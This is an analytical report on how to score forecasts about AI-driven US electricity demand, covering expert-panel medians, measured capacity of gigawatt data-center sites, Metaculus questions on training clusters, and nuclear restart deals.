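Good Judgment Open's question on US electricity generation in 2026 has such a threshold, though more or less by accident. (Generation is higher than consumption, partly because power lines lose some electricity.) In an undated copy of the page, the crowd gave 56% to a total between 4,450 and 4,550 TWh and 22.7% to the next range up. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), released on 10 November, forecasts 4,539 TWh. That is 11 TWh below the 4,550 TWh boundary, less than the country generates in an average day. Scored as a yes/no forecast on that range, the 56% gets a Brier score of 0.19 if the total stays below the boundary and 0.31 if a cold December pushes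 it over.

National electricity demand is a weak test of AI forecasts, partly because weather and efficiency also affect it. The EIA attributes the increase in 2026 partly to a hot summer, and year-to-year changes in sales to homes depend largely on temperature. US consumption was nearly flat for almost two decades while the population and economy grew, because better equipment and the move from manufacturing to services offset the growth. The national total therefore didn't reveal the expansion of computing during those years.

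Changes in data-center growth are also hard to see in national electricity consumption. For anyone forecasting AI, there would be a big difference between 14% and 22% growth in US data-center electricity use in 2025. Starting from Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh, that difference is about 15 TWh, or 0.4% of national consumption, which a mild winter could easily offset.

The commercial sector, which includes data centers, is a somewhat better test. Sales to commercial customers rose from 1,451 TWh in 2024 to 1,493 TWh in 2025, and in July the EIA expected 1,550 TWh for 2026. The 2025 increase of 42 TWh is close to what data centers would have added if, as estimated, they accounted for half of national growth. But the sector also includes offices, shops and hospitals, and changes in their demand may have canceled out. Commercial sales were also harder to predict, and the EIA's December 2025 forecast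 of 1,486 TWh for the year was 7 TWh too low, even though its forecast of the national total was nearly perfect.

Forecasts for 2027 show a clearer effect from data centers. The EIA lowered its 2027 figure slightly in August after the governor of Texas announced a pause on new data-center development, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *AI demand expected to drive U.S. power use to record highs* (2026). The EIA cut the figure again in a later edition, to 4,349 TWh. The forecast for 2026 hardly changed.

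Data centers' share still depends on national demand. The IEA forecasts in *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* that US electricity consumption will grow by close to 2% a year through 2030, which would bring it to about 4,630 TWh. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh would then be 14% of US consumption rather than 11.8%.

### What an expert panel expects for AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, it surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and 1,022 members of the public. One question was what percentage of US electricity will go to training and running AI systems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports these medians:

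| Group | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 3% | 6% | 10% |

These forecasts cover only AI's share, so the scorer should not compare them with Berkeley Lab's 11.8% or EPRI's 9–17%, which also include data centers' other work. The forecasts did not come from Metaculus.

EPRI and the research group Epoch AI put US power demand for AI at about 5 GW in August 2025, according to S&P Global. At that level, AI would use 44 TWh over a year, or about 1% of US electricity. As an interim check on the forecasts, AI's share would have to nearly double each year to reach the experts' forecast of 4% in 2027, and grow by about 70% a year to reach the superforecasters' 3%.

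Reaching 4% in 2027 would take less growth from a higher starting point. One panelist estimated that AI accounts for about 28% of US data centers' electricity, which would have been roughly 1.6% of the national total in 2025. Reaching 4% from there would still take fast growth, at 60% a year. AI would then use nearly half of the electricity that Berkeley Lab's reference case implies for US data centers in 2027.

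The forecasts for 2030 look more reasonable, and possibly a little low. Seven percent of 4,630 TWh is 324 TWh, an average draw of 37 GW. EPRI and Epoch AI expect AI to need more than 50 GW by then. The experts would be about right if that capacity ran at an average of about three quarters of its maximum. Their medians also imply that growth in AI's share will slow abruptly after 2027, to about 20% a year.

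This may be because many panelists, according to LEAP, started from published projections for data centers as a whole, including 7.5% of US electricity in 2030 from Boston Consulting Group and 8.6% in 2035 from Bloomberg. If they treated those projections as limits, there was little room for AI to grow after 2027. Berkeley Lab and EPRI have since published much higher projections, so the same panelists might well give a higher number for 2030 today.

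They also disagreed about efficiency. Those with low forecasts expected better chips and software to save a lot of electricity, and some doubted that AI companies could keep losing money at this rate. Those with high forecasts thought cheaper computing would lead people to use more of it. The IEA's figures for 2025 fit the second view better so far. Energy use per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but AI-focused data centers still used 50% more electricity in 2025.

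## Scoring forecasts of gigawatt sites and power deals

Most of the electricity demand that AI adds is hard to identify in national totals, but a single large site is easy to observe. Satellites photograph it, companies announce its size in gigawatts, and Epoch AI estimates its capacity from cooling equipment, permits and chip counts. Forecasts about a "gigawatt cluster" are still hard to score because the phrase can refer to several quantities.

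### What counts as a gigawatt

Colossus 2 is an AI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Its IT power reached 946 MW in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, which would put the site at about 1.2 GW. A 90% forecast that Colossus 2 would be a gigawatt site by the end of June would therefore have a Brier score of 0.81 using IT power and 0.01 using facility power.

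Companies' own figures can cover even less of a site's power demand. SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing reports "compute power" in megawatts, which Epoch AI takes to mean the power drawn by the GPU servers alone. Colossus 2 had about 830 MW by that measure in June.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the latest estimates, from 6 November. The facility figures below use its default ratios, about 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Amazon and 1.4 for other operators.

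| Site | Users | IT power | Facility power | When IT power passes 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | About 1,240 MW | October 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI | 946 MW | About 1,320 MW | Projected for early 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 MW | About 1,150 MW | Not under the current plan |

New Carlisle is the largest site by IT power, but Colossus 2 may be the largest by facility power.

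These estimates are also rough. About 80% of the time, the IT power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is only about a 55% chance that New Carlisle has more than a gigawatt of IT power, and about a 42% chance that Colossus 2 does. A question that resolves by Epoch AI's published number would still have a clear answer, but that answer wouldn't be strong evidence of the site's actual power.

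Planned capacity is less certain than operating capacity. A Good Judgment Open question on the largest planned US site resolves on 18 December 2026 from Epoch AI's data. When the question opened a year earlier, the largest was Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, at 3,328 MW by 2027 (Good Judgment Open, *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier*, 2025). Epoch AI now uses IT power instead of facility power as its main figure, and it expects Fairwater to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. That is about 2,700 MW of facility power if the ratio of facility to IT power is 1.2, and 3,200 MW if it is 1.4. The question's lowest range ends at 3,000 MW, so the choice of ratio could decide the answer.

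Question writers also have to define where one site ends. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, and share a chip owner or an operator, even if they are not on the same network. At Abilene, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft then partnered with the site's developer, Crusoe, on 900 MW next door, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Abilene could therefore count as one 2.1 GW site or two smaller ones, depending on who operates the buildings.

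A gigawatt site does not imply a gigawatt training run. Three companies use Colossus 2, and Epoch AI estimates that AI's power demand is split about equally between training, experiments and running finished models. A single run can also use more than one site, and Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses.

### Announced dates and delivery

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) named five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026 and gave a month for each. Facility power is typically 1.3 times IT power, so a site needs about 770 MW of IT power to pass 1 GW. The table compares these forecasts with Epoch AI's later estimates.

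| Site | Due | IT power near the due date | IT power later |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | 626 MW (9 February) | 910 MW (23 March) |
| Colossus 2 | February | 239 MW (13 January), 490 MW (6 April) | 946 MW (15 June) |
| Microsoft Fayetteville (borderline) | March | 321 MW (13 February) | At most 824 MW (November) |
| Meta Prometheus | May | 339 MW (18 January) | At most 824 MW (November) |
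| Stargate Abilene | July | 412 MW (28 July) | 824 MW (1 November) |

New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene all passed 1 GW in 2026, but one to four months later than forecast. Fayetteville almost certainly missed its forecast month too. The list gave no probabilities, but if "likely" meant 80%, each of the first three sites would get a Brier score of 0.64 for the month and 0.04 for the year. Epoch AI both made the forecasts and judged the outcomes, so an error in its method could affect both.

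Colossus 2 was built quickly, even though it was late. It reached 946 MW less than 16 months after land clearing began at the end of February 2025. The company had projected 12 months to a gigawatt of facility power.

Even a site's current capacity can be uncertain, as Abilene shows. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI reported that four of the eight buildings were running, with 0.6 GW of facility power. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 MW was operational. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), that implied only two buildings and about 300 MW of facility power. Epoch AI halved its estimate and pushed back its date for the last two buildings from July to November. Anyone who resolved a question on 20 April from Epoch AI's estimate would have used twice the corrected figure.

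The delivery record since then is better. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six buildings, or 618 MW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). The last two buildings, or 206 MW, are less certain because Oracle gave no date for them. Epoch AI assumes that they took as long as an earlier building.

Epoch AI estimates that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The doubling time is closer to a year if calculated only from the first record in that series (237 MW in August 2024) and the latest (1,037 MW in October 2026). A forecast for the next two years would be about a third higher using the faster rate than using the slower one.

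### Question 18236: the largest training cluster

Question 18236 opened in August 2023, less than five months before its first deadline at the end of that year. According to Metaculus, the forecasters' median for 2023 was 27,900 GPUs, with an interquartile range of 23,650 to 33,550, and the answer was 50,900, which is 82% above the median.

The community's baseline score was still positive, at 18.2. A flat forecast would score zero. It spreads its probability from 15,000 to 300,000 GPUs and beyond, so it gives little to any one value. A forecast would score 18.2 if it gave the true value 44% more probability density than the flat forecast throughout. Only 7 people had forecast that year.

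EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) reports that xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a data center with a peak capacity of about 150 MW. That is about 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling. At that rate, the 2023 median forecast converts to 42 MW, the interquartile range to 35–50 MW, and the answer to 76 MW. These figures are probably too high, because many clusters in 2023 used older chips that drew less power. The cluster that trained GPT-4 early that year drew 22 MW.

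The forecasts for 2024 and 2025 can't be scored yet. In November 2025, the list of similar questions on Matthew_Barnett's page showed 200,000 GPUs for 2024 and more than 300,000 for 2025. The list also showed the official answer for 2023, so the 200,000 could be either the official answer for 2024 or the median forecast. Searches found no separate medians for either year.

If 200,000 was the official answer for 2024, it seems high. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site had the computing power of 100,000 H100s from September 2024 and did not reach 200,000 until February 2025. If "more than 300,000" was a forecast, the crowd put over half of its probability above the top of the scale, and its forecast would earn a positive score if the true value was also above the top.

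H100-equivalents measure computing power, not the number of GPUs. The first 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 were a newer Nvidia model and match about 278,000 H100s. Each also uses more electricity than an H100, about 2.2 kilowatts before cooling and 2.8 with it. A cluster of 300,000 GPUs would need about 450 MW with H100s and 850 MW with the newer model.

### Question 30336: a training run and a city

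Metaculus question 30336 is about whether a 2029 training run will match the monthly electricity use of a city of 100,000 people. In June 2026, with 10 forecasters, Metaculus showed 50% for the event itself and 63% for the crowd's median. The figures it gave for December 2024 were 45% and 60%. If the question resolves Yes, the 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25, but a scorer who used the 63% by mistake would report 0.14.

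The US used 4,195 TWh of electricity in 2025, or about 12,300 kilowatt-hours per person, including use by factories and offices. At that rate, 100,000 people use about 102 gigawatt-hours a month, an average draw of 140 MW. The threshold is lower in many cities. San Diego averages about 800 MW, or less than 60 MW per 100,000 residents. At the world's average use per person, 100,000 people would draw about 40 MW.

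The largest training runs were already near the 140 MW threshold in 2025. EPRI estimated their peak power at 100–150 MW, and a run that peaked at 150 MW and averaged three quarters of that would draw about 110 MW on average. Peak power has grown by a factor of 2.2 a year since 2018. At that rate it would reach about 3.5 GW in 2029, roughly 25 times the threshold. EPRI projects 1–2 GW by 2028. Even if growth nearly stopped, a run could pass the threshold.

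Epoch AI estimates that training the final version of Grok 4 took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. The comparison makes more sense if it covers all energy, including fuel for cars and heating. Americans use six or seven times as much total energy as electricity, so the run would have taken about 320 GWh. Over 100 days, that is 97 GWh a month, almost exactly the city's use. If the comparison covers only electricity, the run used about 49 GWh, half of what the city uses in a month, which seems to conflict with the earlier figures. But at 150 MW, the run would then have lasted only two weeks, and the largest runs now take more than 100 days.

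The 50% forecast therefore looks much too low, unless the resolution rule is stricter than the question's title. A scorer should check which city the rule uses, whether a run spread over several sites counts, and who has to supply the number. AI companies rarely publish the electricity use of a training run. If the rule accepts only a company's own figure, the chance that no company publishes one could justify a forecast near 50%.

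### Power deals: signing, licensing and delivery

A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output. The plant may need years of repairs and licensing before it delivers any electricity, so forecasters writing a question about a "nuclear deal" should specify which stage counts.

Microsoft signed a 20-year power purchase agreement with Constellation Energy in 2024 for electricity from Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. Unit 1 is not the reactor that had the 1979 accident. The companies announced a restart target of 2028, which Constellation later moved to 2027.

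Licensing has gone fairly well. In June 2026, US energy regulators approved the transfer of 760 MW of grid connection rights from another plant to Crane, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished its environmental review in September and found no significant impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

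Three Mile Island is not yet supplying power under Microsoft's deal. *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval* (Acharya, 2026) reports that Constellation aims to produce electricity before the end of 2027, but *United States of America* (World Nuclear Association, 2026) gives the target as 2027–2028. An 80% forecast that Microsoft would have a nuclear deal there by the end of 2027 would get a Brier score of 0.04 if signing counts, but 0.64 if the plant has to be running and the restart slips into 2028.

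The Palisades plant in Michigan shows that a restart can be delayed even in its final stage. Its owner, Holtec International, finished the last major projects by early July 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart*, 2026). On 31 August, Holtec announced that fuel loading had started (Holtec International, *Holtec Announces Start of Fuel Loading at Palisades Nuclear Power Plant*, 2026). Three weeks later, it announced that it had stopped loading because a fuel assembly had tilted. The NRC allowed the company to retrieve the assembly in October (Combs, *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings*, 2026).

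Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the Palisades plant could restart by late November, according to a Michigan Public report cited in EconoTimes' *Holtec Gives No Palisades Restart Date Despite Wright’s Forecast* (2026). Holtec gave no date. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports that on 30 November the reactor was loaded with fuel but in cold shutdown, so it was not producing power. Wright's other forecast, a restart before 2027, is still open.

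If Crane also needs at least three months from the start of fuel loading to first power, Constellation must start loading by about September 2027 to meet its target.

Electricity cooperatives have contracted to buy Palisades' output, so it would not count as a data-center deal. It is one of three closed nuclear plants that US companies are trying to revive, according to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). NextEra and Google signed a 25-year agreement in October 2025 to restart Duane Arnold in Iowa, with a target of early 2029.

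### What Metaculus asks about nuclear power

Metaculus question 10648, *How many nuclear reactors will be in operation in the US* (2022), is about the number operating at the end of 2030. In the latest forecast found, from July 2025, 22 forecasters had a median of 95.8 reactors, with an interquartile range of 92.1 to 103.9.

The US had 94 operable reactors on 1 October 2026 and none under construction, by the World Nuclear Association's count. The total will be 97 if that count excludes the three restarts, all three succeed, and no other reactor closes. With two restarts it will be 96, very close to the median. The median looks reasonable, but the top of the distribution looks too high. Reaching 104 would take all three restarts and seven new reactors in about four years. The crowd also gave a 6.4% chance of more than 150 reactors, which is hard to defend unless very small reactors count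 toward the total and companies build dozens of them.

This question is a poor test of AI's demand for power. A Palisades restart would raise the total without supplying a data center. A $4.3 billion deal between Constellation and Google will add 890 MW by upgrading existing reactors, according to Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*. That is about as much power as Crane will produce, but it won't change the number of reactors.

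The question about a nuclear-powered data center on a military base is closer to AI. In October 2025, the Metaculus community prediction that the US will start the process before 2029 was 56%, with 23 forecasters, up from about 28% in August. If the question resolves Yes, the 56% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.19 and the 28% forecast would get 0.52. If it resolves No, the scores would be 0.31 and 0.08.

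Searches found no newer Metaculus value. According to Octagon AI, a copy of the contract page saved in June 2026 showed that traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave 58% to a nearly identical question. That question's deadline is a year later, at the end of 2029.

So far the reactors and the data centers are mostly separate projects. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Army to build a reactor at a US base and have it running within three years, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025). The Air Force wants to lease base land for AI data centers of at least 100 MW, according to the US Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. Neither project alone is a nuclear-powered data center, but "start the process" is an easy requirement to meet, and an official announcement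 that joins the two might be enough. Kalshi's rule accepts government press releases and memoranda as evidence. A forecaster who expects Metaculus's administrators to be equally lenient could reasonably go above 56%.

Searches found no Metaculus question on a power purchase agreement (PPA) itself. The nearest comparison is Manifold's *Will AI-linked nuclear power deals total 15 GW by EOY2026?* Traders gave it a 39% chance in an undated copy. The market counts the full capacity of every binding agreement that names AI, cloud computing or data centers as the use. Crane's 880 MW would count from the day of signing if the contract's wording qualifies, even if the plant never restarts.
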